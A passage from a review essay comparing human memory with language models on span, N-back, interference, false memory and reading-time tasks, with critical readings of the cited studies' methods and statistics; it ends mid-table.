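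The N-back scores look human-like partly because they are plain accuracies. In Gong and colleagues' sequences, 8 of the 24 letters were matches, so a model that always answered "no match" would score 67%. If the sequences here had a similar share of matches, Llama-3.1-8B's 68% on 2-back and 67% on 3-back would be about the same as always answering "no match", even though its 3-back score is only 8 points below the human estimate. Low scores may also come from misunderstanding the task, as Hu and Lewis argue.

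The tests rank the models differently. Qwen2-7B was the best of the six on 2-back and 3-back but the worst on reading span and backward digits. Larger models tended to have higher average spans (a correlation of .82 across only six models), but Qwen2-72B did worse than Qwen2-7B at every N-back load.

A larger study, *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), supports this conclusion. It gave 54 open models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with published human data. Digit span and N-back scores correlated at .32 across people but only .08 across models. The human correlation may reflect a shared limit. Because the two scores are almost unrelated across these models, averaging them into a "working-memory capacity" would not measure any one ability.

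Hou and colleagues also found the opposite result for operation span, with models putting 58% of the letters in the right position, against 76% for people. Much of the disagreement comes from which models were tested. Some of theirs had well under a billion weights, and the 33 models that got at least half of the shortest lists right averaged slightly above people, though the difference was not reliable. The human baselines also differ, at 76% here and 53% in the table above. Models that score over 90% beat both baselines, but a score of 65% would be above the human average in the table and below it in Hou and colleagues' study.

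### Why reversal is hard

The 0% to 83% range for backward lists exaggerates how much the models differ. The human estimate of zero implies that an answer counted only if the whole list was right, since people would get some of the 15 digits right. If errors were independent, a model that got each digit right with probability p would get the whole list right with probability p¹⁵. Llama-3.1-70B's 83% would then correspond to about 99% per digit, and Llama-3.1-8B's 18% to about 89%.

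Still, the same models made almost no errors on 50 digits forwards, so reversal must add a difficulty of its own. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* tested 15 frontier models, which were nearly perfect on forward span and collapsed on backward span. The paper draws its explanation from research on people, whose memories can interfere with one another when rearranged. On this account, a context window stores the digits but does not prevent the interference.

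The list 4, 7, 2, 7, 9 shows where interference could come from. In forward recall, a model that has just written 4, 7 can search its input for that pair, which occurs once, and copy the 2 that follows. Induction heads do roughly this. In backward recall, the model has just written 9, 7, a pair that doesn't appear in the list, so it has to find 7, 9 instead and copy the digit before it. If it searches only for 7, it will find two and could copy the 4 before the first one. A list of 15 digits always contains repeats, so this problem comes up often. Comparing digit lists with lists of 15 different words would show how much of the difficulty comes from repeated items.

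The direction of search seems to matter even without repeats. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) describes training a model to make a chain of lookups in a table in its input. Normally the model finds an entry on the left of a line and reads the answer from the right. When it had to find the entry on the right and give the one on the left, it failed to learn to chain the lookups. With the same amount of training, it learned to chain them almost perfectly when the reversed table was written out in the input. Both versions required the same number of steps, so the number of steps does not explain the failure.

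Counting positions from the end is another way to reverse a list, but Zhang, Xiong and colleagues' models did this poorly.

People find reversal harder too. Hou and colleagues report that models were 42 percentage points less accurate backwards than forwards, while people were only 5 points less accurate. But the human test adapted the length of the lists to each person's performance, which gave people longer lists in the direction they found easier and so narrowed their gap in accuracy. Results at a fixed length are more informative. People recalled three digits backwards correctly 96% of the time, compared with 61% for the models. On nine digits forwards, the models were right 75% of the time and people 33%. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion weights, the gap between forward and backward accuracy was only 15 points larger than in people, and only five of these models had a larger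 gap than people.

### Does the collapse persist in newer models?

Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, tested successive Gemini models with 18 lists of 2 to 1,600 items in each direction. The models had to choose the correct sequence from four options rather than write it out, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

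| Gemini model | Same order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash | 67% | 39% |
| 1.5 Pro | 72% | 56% |
| 2.5 Flash | 94% | 67% |
| 2.5 Pro | 100% | 89% |
| 3.0 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% |

Every model that made errors found backward recall harder than forward recall, and the difference disappeared with the two newest models. But list length matters as much as model generation. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 39% here, yet it got the top score on the digit-span part of a standard human intelligence test, where backward lists stop at eight digits.

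The study's reversal test also asks the model to choose an answer, which is easier than producing one. In the six-digit example, the wrong options are small variations on the right one, and a model could find the right one without seeing the original list by taking the most common digit at each position. If the longer items have the same weakness, a model could score well without reversing anything. There is no evidence that the Gemini models did this, but a test that requires the full reversed list would rule it out.

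Other recent results also count against a general collapse. Wang and colleagues compared models with 50 people and report near-ceiling scores on reverse digit span for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and several smaller models. A frontier model could still collapse on longer lists, or when it has to answer immediately.

Reasoning before answering should especially help with reversal. A model could number the digits, write them out in the opposite order and copy the result, which turns a backward search into a forward one. For their main test, de Langis and colleagues used a prompt that allowed only the reversed digits in the answer. When they tried reasoning models, the extra text improved backward span for the weaker ones but did not make them perfect. Some reasoned in circles or invented material, even though the task was simple. These models were small, with about 8 to 32 billion weights, so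 their failures are weak evidence of how current frontier models reason.

The newest models in these studies, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, date from before the summer of 2026. They already score close to the maximum on the easier versions of the test. A useful test for later models would be to write several hundred digits in reverse order, once with reasoning and once without.

### The link with reasoning puzzles

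Across the 15 frontier models, backward span correlated significantly with scores on two sets of puzzles, Raven's Progressive Matrices and ARC-AGI-1. Both require finding the rule behind visual patterns, and psychologists use Raven's to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The study proposes backward span as a benchmark for the "working" part of working memory in models.

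The correlation could arise without any special link between the two abilities. With 15 models, a correlation must be at least .51 to be significant in the usual two-sided test, which corresponds to the two scores sharing about a quarter of their variation. General differences between models could easily produce a correlation that large. Among Hou and colleagues' 54 models, a single dimension accounted for 39% of the variation in 13 quite different tasks and correlated .80 with the logarithm of model size. A better test would be whether backward span still predicts puzzle scores among models of similar size and general ability.

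### Recognition without a serial-position curve

Span tests usually report one score per list, which hides where in the list the errors occur. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4.1 for a serial-position effect using lists of 12 words. The model recognised every studied word at every position, as did Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

Romuald Janik's *Aspects of Human Memory and Large Language Models* (2023) had earlier claimed that language models show primacy and recency. The newer result does not refute this, because GPT-4.1, like Morita's transformer, made no errors that could form a curve. Cao and colleagues used a U-shaped human curve from recall for comparison, but they acknowledge that human recognition curves are usually flatter. Finding a curve in GPT-4.1 would require much longer lists or a recall task.

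Recall tests on weaker models gave different results. Hou and colleagues used a clinical test in which people hear the same 16 words five times and recall as many as they can after each presentation. People recalled 7.2 words at first and gained about 1.5 with each repetition, while the models started at 13.5 and lost about 0.3 per repetition. The models could see the list throughout, so a fairer comparison would be with a person copying from a sheet of paper, who would probably get all 16.

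### Confusing facts that share words

Cao and colleagues found errors when items overlapped. They gave GPT-4.1 facts such as "The doctor is in the park" and then asked about those facts and about new combinations of the same people and places. Accuracy fell, with some fluctuation, as the list grew from 32 to 40 facts. They count this as a human-like list-length effect, but note that in human recognition the effect becomes small or disappears when experimenters control for delay and attention. If those controlled studies are right, GPT-4.1 differs from people in this respect.

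The fan effect is a decline in recognition performance as one thing is linked to more others. The fan is the number of facts in which a thing appears, so a doctor who is in the park, the bank and the church has a fan of 3. With 32 facts, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 99.1% at a fan of 1 to 91.5% at a fan of 2. In a larger experiment with invented names for objects and places, the fan went up to 20. The model still accepted nearly all studied pairs (97% at a fan of 1, 99% at 20), but its false alarms on new combinations rose from 17% to 53%. It recognized the individual words but increasingly failed to distinguish the pairs it had studied from new ones. Oberauer's participants made a similar mistake with lists of words.

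The exact slope is less certain. False alarms hardly changed between a fan of 1 and a fan of 2, where the smaller experiment had found its effect. At the top of the range, a fan of 20 uses up all 400 possible pairs of 20 objects and 20 places, so the new combinations at that level seem to have needed words from other levels, which could make them easier or harder to reject. False alarms also rose from 13% to 65% during the test, as questions and answers accumulated in the model's context.

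In people, the fan effect appears mainly as slower responses. Some experiments find that accuracy reaches the same level once people have enough time, while others find that it stays lower. A model's accuracy therefore corresponds only indirectly to the original human finding.

### False memories

People who study *bed*, *rest*, *tired* and *dream* often remember seeing the theme word, *sleep*, which was not on the list. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 eight such lists, totalling 120 words. It wrongly recognised 11% of the theme words and 5% of unrelated new words, and it recognised every studied word even after a delay filled with arithmetic. They call this human-like, but the effect is very small, and the two open models in the study rejected every theme word.

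People accepted 77% of related lures and 31% of unrelated words, a difference of 46 percentage points. The models that Hou and colleagues tested accepted 45% and 29% on average, a difference of 16 points, compared with 6 for GPT-4.1. But among the 21 models that could reliably tell studied words from new ones, the difference was about 40 points, close to the human figure.

Some models make this error about as often as people do, while GPT-4.1 hardly makes it. Unlike Centaur, a model built to predict people's choices in experiments, GPT-4.1 had not been fine-tuned on human answers. But Cao and colleagues took their lists from a well-known 1995 study, and a model that has read about that study might recognise *sleep* as the trick word. Testing GPT-4.1 on lists built from word associations that no published experiment has used would show whether it resists the illusion or has only learned about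 it.

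## Interference between old and updated information

In Cao and colleagues' tests, every fact remained true as the list grew. But in many real tasks, new information replaces old, as when a nurse takes a patient's blood pressure every hour and a doctor wants the latest reading. Psychologists call it proactive interference when earlier readings make the latest one harder to remember, and retroactive interference when later readings make an earlier one harder to remember.

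### Both kinds in people

The classic experiment uses two lists of word pairs with the same cues. A person learns "table, river", then "table, candle", and later sees "table" alone. Asking for "candle" tests for proactive interference, and asking for "river" tests for retroactive interference.

According to MacLeod's *Interference theory*, retroactive interference tends to be stronger than proactive interference soon after learning, but the difference can disappear with time. In a 1948 experiment by Benton Underwood, people who had learned two lists recalled the second better than the first after five hours, but recalled both equally well after two days.

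Other experiments show proactive interference. Underwood later compared studies in which people recalled a list after 24 hours, and found that they forgot more of it if they had learned more lists beforehand. The effect also appears within seconds. When people see three fruits, count backwards and then recall them, they do worse on each of the next few trials with fruits, but recover when the words change to animals. *When Does Episodic Memory Contribute to Performance in Tests of Working Memory?* reports that the interference builds up over about four or five trials.

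Small amounts of information in working memory seem to be protected from interference. *When Load is Low, Working Memory is Shielded From Long-Term Memory's Influence* cites several studies in which earlier trials did not affect recall when the load was within working-memory capacity, though results from some recognition experiments conflict with this. Constant updating may weaken this protection. In N-back experiments, Szmalec, Verbruggen and colleagues found that constant updating prevents people from linking items firmly to their contexts (*Control of interference during working memory updating*, 2011).

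### One stream, two questions

Suppose a model reads this stream, in which each key (fruit, metal or bird) receives three values:

fruit: plum; metal: zinc; fruit: fig; bird: wren; metal: tin; fruit: pear; bird: crow; metal: lead; bird: owl

Suppose a model reads a sequence in which the fruit is plum, then fig, then pear. If it answers "fig" when asked for the latest fruit, it shows proactive interference, because an older value has displaced the newer one. If it answers "fig" when asked for the first fruit, it shows retroactive interference, because a newer value has displaced the older one.

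Chupei Wang and Jiaqiu Vince Sun used a much longer version in *Unable to Forget*. Their main test had 46 keys, each with 3 to 400 values, so the longest stream contained 18,400 pairs. They asked models with 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters for the latest value of every key.

Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 10 to 20 updates per key lowers accuracy about as much as going from 100 to 200. Larger models declined more slowly. At low loads, wrong answers were mostly values that came just before the latest one. At higher loads, they came from further back, and some had never appeared in the stream.

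The distance between a key's latest value and the question cannot explain the decline. In a random stream, an average of about 34 pairs follow a key's latest value when each key has three updates, and only about 45 when each has 400. The shape of the decline does depend on the order of the stream. When the updates came in a fixed order, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a certain load and then dropped abruptly to near zero.

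### Is this a working-memory capacity?

Wang and Sun argue that models have a limited capacity to resist interference, which is separate from the length of their context window and resembles human working memory. Their main evidence is that accuracy fell in a similar way when they raised the load by other means.

In one test, the stream always had 46 keys with 125 or 350 updates each, but the number of keys the model had to track and report varied. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was almost perfect with two keys and below 5% with all 46. Stream length cannot explain the drop, because it was the same in both cases. Outdated values alone cannot explain it either, because each of the two keys had at least 124 of them.

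This result also counts against the explanation in *Learning to Forget* (2026) that models struggle because they have no way to exclude outdated entries from attention. Maverick could evidently disregard those entries when it had only two answers to give. The difficulty might come from keeping track of many keys or from writing out many answers. People also have trouble giving many answers, because recalling some items makes the rest harder to recall. Naming all 46 keys before the stream but asking about only two afterwards would distinguish between these two explanations.

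In another test, each value consisted of several words run together. With ten words per value, every model scored below 40%, and with forty, most scored near zero. Wang and Sun compare this to the difficulty people have remembering lists of long words. But the model had to reproduce the whole string exactly. If it got each word right 91% of the time, independently of the others, it would get 39% of ten-word strings and 2% of forty-word strings right. This scoring could therefore produce the steep fall without any extra interference.

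The evidence that context length makes no difference is fairly weak. Model size predicted resistance to interference and context length did not, but together they accounted for only 26% of the variation in resistance. About two-thirds of the non-reasoning models had nearly the same context length, 128,000 to 131,000 tokens, so an effect of context length would have been hard to detect.

### Telling a model to forget

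Wang and Sun inserted instructions to forget the earlier values of a key or focus on what followed. The instructions helped little, and the one to forget made GPT-4.1-mini perform worse. Errors clustered around the values just before the instruction, as if it had drawn attention to them. Reasoning before answering didn't help in three of four comparisons.

Inserting a fake exchange partway through the stream worked better. The researchers added a question about the current values and an invented answer, then presented the remaining updates as a new task. Gemini 2.0 Flash was as accurate with 150 updates per key as it normally was with 30 to 45. Accuracy still fell as updates increased, and the method would be of little use to someone who also needs the earlier values.

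Telling people to forget some items reduces interference with the rest but doesn't eliminate it. MacLeod describes a 1965 experiment in which people were told they could forget 10 of 20 items. They remembered the other 10 better than people who had to keep all 20, but worse than people who had seen only 10.

### What the human comparison rests on

Wang and Sun say the models' accuracy keeps falling as updates accumulate, while people's supposedly stops falling after a certain number. They did not test people themselves, but cite Oberauer and Vockenberg's *Updating of working memory* (2009), in which people updated a few letters or patterns up to 20 times per trial. People were faster when an item they had already replaced came back in its old location than when it appeared in a different one. So traces of outdated items remained, which fits poorly with the idea that people simply remove them.

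A plateau would also be hard to recognise over so short a range, because a curve that falls with the logarithm of the number of updates flattens too. On such a curve, a model that went from 100% at 3 updates to 0% at 400 would lose 14 percentage points between 10 and 20 updates, but less than one point between 390 and 400.

The closest human task is called keeping track. *Memory for Continually Changing Information* (Schoppek, 2000) analyses an experiment by Venturino in which 100 people followed two, four or six values, such as the number of firefighters on each of several fire engines. In one of the four conditions, they instead had to remember the recent history of a single value. Updates came every seven seconds, 75 to 105 per block, with occasional questions. People did worse as they tracked more values, especially when all the values were of the same kind.

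In 44% of their errors, the answer given was the value just before the current one. Random wrong answers would have matched that value about 20% of the time, because there were six possible values of each kind. People and models therefore make the same sort of mistake. But the experiment cannot show which of them resists interference better, because people tracked at most six values while the models tracked 46. It also did not measure how accuracy changed as updates accumulated.

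### First values and latest values

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) asked models for either the first or the latest values in the same streams. Each stream had 46 keys, with 3 to 300 values per key. They tested 54 models and obtained complete results for 39. With three values per key, the models averaged about 94% on both questions. With 300, they averaged 25% on first values and 3% on latest values.

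Chattaraj and Raj scored each model by the area under its accuracy curve, which has a maximum of about 188. All 39 models scored higher on first values, so proactive interference lowered their scores more than retroactive interference did. The average gap was 69.5 points, or 1.73 times the standard deviation of the gaps (Cohen's d).

| Model | First values | Latest values |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |
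| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 162.5 | 123.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 178.4 | 170.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 141.7 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 126.1 | 1.0 |

Some of these scores look unreliable. GPT-5 and o1 have the same first-value score, even though at 300 values per key GPT-5 got 38% right and o1 got 100%.

The two scores correlated at only .21 across models. Chattaraj and Raj take this as evidence of two separate mechanisms, but with 39 models the 95% confidence interval runs from −.11 to .49, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

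They also report that model size accounted for 49% of the variation in first-value scores and only 6% in latest-value scores. However, 26 of the 39 models are proprietary, and their sizes are estimates. The paper's table lists GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions with the same 1,760 billion parameters, which is implausible. Among the 13 open models, the logarithm of size correlates at about .68 with first-value scores and .59 with latest-value scores. The .59 correlation depends heavily on the two smallest models, so it doesn't show that size helps equally with both scores, but it does make it doubtful that size helps only first-value scores.

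The errors were more alike than the two-mechanism account suggests. Models gave no value in 51% of errors on first values and 43% of errors on latest values. When they did give a wrong value, it was one the right key had held at another time in about 93% and 98% of cases, respectively.

When each key had 200 or more values, a model's accuracy in reporting the latest values from any one stream tended to be either above 85% or below 5%. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that attention settles on either early or recent values. A limited store would more naturally produce middling scores across 46 answers. The split could also occur because a model sometimes misapplied the whole instruction, as Hu and Lewis found with N-back.

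### The opposite of human memory?

Chattaraj and Raj call their result the reverse of the human pattern, in which retroactive interference is usually stronger than proactive interference. That pattern comes from experiments in which each cue has two answers, usually learned over several trials and tested after a delay. The models read each cue-answer pair once, had up to 300 answers per cue, and still had access to the whole stream when they answered.

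With three values per key, the condition closest to the human experiments, the models did equally well on both questions. The gap appears only at loads that nobody has tested on people. I would guess that people would do better on the latest of 300 fruits than on the first, which would support the claim of a reversal.

A closer human comparison at low load would be the task in *Working Memory Capacity as a Determinant of Proactive Interference and Auditory Distraction*. People see four words and then five more, and have to remember only the second group. They recall the target word less often if the first group contains a word from the same category. The same lists would work for models, and asking half of the participants for the word from the first group would also measure how much the newer words interfere with memory for the older ones.

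Until someone runs such a test, the case for a parallel between people and models is stronger than the case for a reversal. The parallel is only in the kind of error, since both give outdated answers that belong to the right cue. These errors could have quite different causes in people and models, as the N-back results also showed.

### What this adds on primacy

The advantage for first values looks like strong evidence of primacy, because the latest values are much closer to the question. Chattaraj and Raj attribute this advantage to causal masking and attention sinks, but they did not measure attention.

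The layout of the stream could also explain the imbalance. The stream seems to begin with a block of 46 pairs that introduces each key once, so a model can give the first values by copying that block. When each key has many updates, the latest values are scattered over roughly the last 200 pairs and mixed with outdated ones. Causal masking adds to the imbalance because a model processes each pair using only that pair and the ones before it. This is enough to identify "plum" as the first fruit, but not to determine whether "pear" is the last.

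The positions of the wrong answers do not clearly show primacy either. On a scale from 0 for a key's first value to 1 for its last, random wrong answers among three values would average .75 when the first value is correct and .25 when the last is correct. The actual averages were .72 and .12, so only the second suggests a pull towards the start. As the number of values grew, both averages moved towards the middle, as they would if the wrong answers were random.

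The gap also varies between developers, averaging 17 points for the seven Claude models and 81 for the other 32. All are transformers, so a bias built into transformer attention cannot fully explain the gap, and training is a likely reason for the difference. Testing the models on a stream that also ended with a block of 46 pairs, one for each key, would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the layout.

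## Forgetting over intervening text, and models built to forget

In the update streams, the text between a value and the question was more of the same material, whereas a retention interval more often contains something unrelated. Blank delays had little effect on the networks tested in WorM, and a language model has no clock, so for these models a delay means intervening text.

### A list repeated after a story

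In *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022) put lists of nouns into a short story in which Mary writes down a list before a meeting, takes a coffee break afterwards, and then reads the list again. The model predicts each next word as usual, with no instruction to remember anything, and the researchers measure how much better it predicts the list the second time.

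Their measure is surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Repeat surprisal is the second list's average surprisal as a percentage of the first list's, leaving out the first noun of each. A model with no memory of the list scores about 100%, and one that gives every repeated noun a probability of 1 scores 0%. The table gives median scores for lists of ten nouns.

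| Model | Same nouns, same order | Same nouns, new order | New nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2% | 58% | 96% |
| 12-layer transformer trained on a smaller corpus | 88% | 92% | 99% |

These percentages are easy to misread because surprisal is a logarithm. Suppose a noun has a surprisal of 15 bits in the first list, which means its probability is about 1 in 33,000. Its probability would be about 81% at 2% of that surprisal, but only about 1 in 9,400 at 88%.

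GPT-2 showed almost no effect of list length between three and ten nouns, or of delay between 26 and 435 tokens. The new-order lists suggest that it did this by putting most of its probability on whichever noun had come next the first time, as an induction head would. Assuming 15 bits, its 58% on those lists is almost 9 bits per noun. A model that retained the ten nouns but not their order would need only about 2 bits per noun, since it would be choosing among nine nouns, then eight, and so on. By contrast, Oberauer found that people tend to remember the words but forget their positions.

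An LSTM retained far less. With 26 tokens between the lists, its surprisal on the second list fell by about 5%, and only if the nouns belonged to one category, such as birds. With four tokens, it fell by 5% for three unrelated nouns and 12% for three related ones. Reordering the second list made no difference. Armeni and colleagues conclude that the LSTM retains the gist of a list, weighted towards its first items, while transformers can retrieve individual words.

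The contrast between GPT-2 and the LSTM exaggerates the role of architecture, because GPT-2 learned from a much larger corpus. The smaller-corpus transformer is a fairer comparison, since it learned from the same text as the LSTM and predicted ordinary text about equally well. It remembered more than the LSTM, but the difference between them was much smaller than the difference between the two transformers. A transformer with random weights showed no memory for the list. Recurrent networks can also remember order, as Botvinick and Plaut's network recalled letters in order after being trained to do so.

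Even when a transformer can retrieve earlier text, it may not act on it. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) found that three language models followed formatting instructions less often when they were also given other tasks. DeepSeek-V3.1's compliance fell the most, by about 10 percentage points on average. Adding a final sentence that reminded the models to follow all the formatting instructions raised compliance from 67–87% to at least 90%. The reminder did not repeat the instructions, so the models must still have been able to retrieve them.

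### People and GPT-2 on repeated text

In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) gave people a comparable test. They used five passages from spoken stories, most of them 50 to 70 words long, and repeated each passage one to three times, back to back. A hundred people saw the words one at a time, for 400 milliseconds each. About every 13 words, the text stopped, the previous ten words appeared, and the participant had ten seconds to type the next one. GPT-2 predicted the same words.

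On the first presentation of one passage, the words people found easy also tended to be easy for GPT-2, with a correlation of .87. The correlation fell to .24 on the second presentation and .05 on the third. People improved a little each time, whereas GPT-2 was nearly perfect from the second presentation on.

The fall to .05 partly reflects that ceiling. If a model gets almost every word right, its accuracy hardly varies from word to word and cannot correlate strongly with anything. The results clearly show that GPT-2 remembers much more than people do, but they don't show that the words hardest for GPT-2 differ from those hardest for people. The procedure may also have helped people, because they saw the correct word after each mistake and half of each person's prompts came at the same place in every presentation.

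Induction heads, which first appeared in the sixth of GPT-2's twelve layers, seemed to be responsible for the copying. Vaidya and colleagues tried to weaken them with a recency bias based on evidence that human memory declines as a power of time. For a word k positions back, they added this amount to a head's attention score before the softmax:

b(k) = α × k^(−exp(β))

Each head has its own α and β. One example in the paper has α = 0.373 and β = 0.0049, which makes the exponent almost exactly −1. The bias is then 0.373 for the previous word, 0.037 for the word ten back and 0.006 for the word 64 back. After the softmax, the bias raises the previous word's weight by about 44% relative to that of the word 64 back.

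Vaidya and colleagues fitted the biases to human answers on one passage and tested them on the other four. With biases in layer 6, the model's correlation with people rose by about .2 on repeated presentations and fell by about .03 on first presentations. These biases also made GPT-2 worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity (2 to the power of the average surprisal) by more than 40%, or about half a bit of surprisal per word. They preferred layer 9, where the correlation improved most and perplexity rose by about 15%.

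The model probably did not gain a human forgetting curve. In layer 6, the fitted biases moved attention to the current word and away from everything else the researchers measured, including the five most recent words. A head that attends only to the current word retrieves nothing from earlier ones, so the biases may have worked mainly by disabling retrieval. The biases also helped in layers before the induction heads. Comparing them with a bias that weakens attention to all earlier words equally would show whether the power law matters.

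### Memory and reading times

Researchers can also compare models with people word by word, using reading times instead of recall. People spend longer on words they find hard to predict, so a language model's surprisal should help predict reading times. To measure a model's fit to human reading, researchers run one regression with basic predictors such as word length and frequency and another that adds surprisal, then calculate the gain in log-likelihood.

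*The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking* (Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues, 2024) used eye-tracking data from 360 people who read ten newspaper articles and then reread two of them. When a language model's input included the first reading, which gave it perfect memory of the text, surprisal on the second reading dropped almost to zero and did not predict reading times. When the input left out the first reading, surprisal still predicted rereading times, though less well than it predicted first-reading times.

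Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, see this as part of a wider problem. Until about 2022, models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better, but with the larger models since then, the relationship has reversed. They attribute the reversal to models knowing far more facts and phrases than any reader and remembering the preceding text almost perfectly. For example, readers slow down at "ate" in "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt" because they struggle to find its subject, but models' surprisal does not rise enough there to match the slowdown. Oh and Linzen recommend building models with human-like memory.

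### Fleeting memory

Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, did this from the start of training. They trained small transformers, with 14 million weights, on 10 or 100 million words of text chosen to resemble what children hear and read. In half of the models, each attention weight was multiplied by a retention value that depends on distance. For a token d positions back, it is

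B(d) = 1, if d < E

B(d) = 1 − ((d − E + 1) / (n − E))^c, if d ≥ E

where n is the length of the context window, E is the size of a buffer with perfect memory, and c sets the speed of forgetting (a smaller c means faster forgetting). With n = 256, E = 10 and c = 0.2, for instance, the last nine tokens keep their full weight. A token 10 back keeps 67%, one 20 back keeps 46%, and one 100 back keeps 18%.

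Without the buffer, forgetting made the models slightly worse at predicting text. They also made spelling mistakes, because many words span several tokens and the models forgot how those words began. With a buffer of ten tokens, or about seven words, forgetting helped. The table shows how these models differed from otherwise identical ones with perfect memory. A lower loss means better prediction of text, and in the grammar test a model has to identify which of two similar sentences is grammatical.

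| Training text | Loss | Grammar test | Fit to self-paced reading | Fit to eye-tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | −0.0135 | +1.0 points | −176 | −17 |
| 100 million words | −0.0207 | +2.3 points | −98 | −18 |

The improvement in loss is tiny, about as large as the variation between training runs with different random starting points. But it is reliable, because the researchers compared ten pairs of models that shared a starting point and training order. Their simplest explanation is that most grammatical relationships connect nearby words, so a model that has to favour nearby words doesn't need to learn this from its limited data. They expect the benefit to shrink with the far larger training sets of commercial models.

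The worse fit to reading times is harder to explain. Earlier studies attributed similar declines to huge training sets or to memorised rare words, but the training sets here were small. The errors did increase most on rare words, as expected if the models had memorised them, but not because the models predicted those words too well.

Perhaps the models forgot words that readers remember. Someone reading a story keeps the main character in mind for pages, so a rare surname is easy to read by its fifth appearance. A model that gives little weight to anything 50 tokens back might still assign the name a low probability. Comparing the first and later appearances of the same rare words would test this. If the explanation is right, the models with fleeting memory should do worse mainly on the later appearances.

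### Does another kind of forgetting fit better?

A different form of decay had earlier improved the fit to reading times. In *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024) used ALiBi, the steady distance penalty on attention scores that failed on Gong's N-back task. A small transformer trained with ALiBi had a log-likelihood gain over 400 higher than a standard transformer's across six collections of reading times. Adding ALiBi only after training made the fit worse.

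Thamma and Heilbron applied the same decay to every head, whereas the four heads in each layer of Clark and colleagues' model had different slopes (1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and 1/256). For a token ten positions back, the steepest slope multiplies its weight by 0.08 before normalisation and the shallowest by 0.96, so some heads hardly forget. Clark and colleagues found that this mixture was important to the improvement. Such a model can focus on recent words while still keeping track of the main character.

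Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static and Linear*, compared several kinds of forgetting across two model sizes and three training sets. None fitted reading times significantly better than a standard transformer in any of the six combinations of size and training set. ALiBi fitted better than the standard model in only two, both with the larger model, and not significantly. Cutting off attention after two, three or five tokens made the fit significantly worse every time.

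The mechanisms that did best, though not by a significant margin, depend on what comes between two words rather than on how far apart they are. In the Forgetting Transformer, each word has a retention factor between 0 and 1, and the weight of an earlier word is multiplied by the factors of all the words after it. Three later words with factors of .99, .99 and .50 would roughly halve its weight, while three factors of .99 would barely change it. This type of mechanism ranked first in five of the six combinations. Bu and colleagues see this as tentative support for interference over decay.

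The slight advantage of these mechanisms might simply come from better prediction of text, not from human-like memory. The researchers chose them partly because earlier work had found that they improve language modelling. Across the researchers' models, better prediction went with a better fit to reading times, with a correlation of −.92 between perplexity and fit. Comparing models of equal perplexity would separate the two explanations.

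### Ten memory tasks for people and models

Wang and colleagues, whose N-back results came up earlier, tested whether existing language models can imitate human forgetting when asked to. They gave 50 people and nine models ten tasks. Three were N-back, forward digit span and backward digit span. Five others were recognising repeated words, tracking who lives in which city as people move, answering questions about a factual passage, answering questions about the order of events in a story, and retelling a story. In the other two, participants studied a map or a set of crafting recipes for a minute and then answered questions about routes or ingredients.

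With ordinary instructions, the models were close to perfect on most tasks. People's digit span averaged 6.88, while every model repeated lists of up to 20 digits, the longest in the test. The exceptions included Qwen3-30B-Thinking, which kept track of fewer people's cities than the human participants did.

The researchers next told the models to simulate a participant in a psychology experiment. A stronger prompt added that people have limited memory and sometimes make mistakes. Neither prompt changed the digit spans of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, but both made GPT-5.4 more accurate on the city task. The stronger prompt reduced Qwen3-30B-Thinking's digit span to 4.3, well below the human average. Prompting helped many models only when the task was to retell a story.

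Showing GPT-5.4 the complete answers of five real participants made its scores more human-like, but only if those participants had done the same task. Examples from word recognition did not help with digit span, nor did examples from digit span help with word recognition. GPT-5.4 seems to have copied the typical scores on a task without inferring a general limit on memory.

### A memory with four entries

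Wang and colleagues then tested the model in two phases. In the first, the model sees the material and can write to a store with four entries, a number based on Cowan's estimate of human capacity. Each entry has a short label and a text of any length. In the second, the model no longer sees the original text and has to answer from the store alone. The table compares average scores, with the maximum for each task in brackets.

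| Task | People | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 with store | Claude Opus 4.6 with store | Qwen3-8B (reasoning) with store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits forwards (20) | 6.9 | 20 | 19 | 20 | 7 |
| Digits backwards (20) | 5.9 | 20 | 12 | 17 | 8 |
| Recognising repeated words (100) | 34.5 | 100 | 19.2 | 40.2 | 46.6 |
| Who lives where (10) | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 10 | 6.9 |
| Questions on a passage (10) | 7.1 | 10 | 9.5 | 10 | 8.2 |
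| Routes on a map (15) | 11.0 | 15 | 14.9 | 14.4 | 13.8 |

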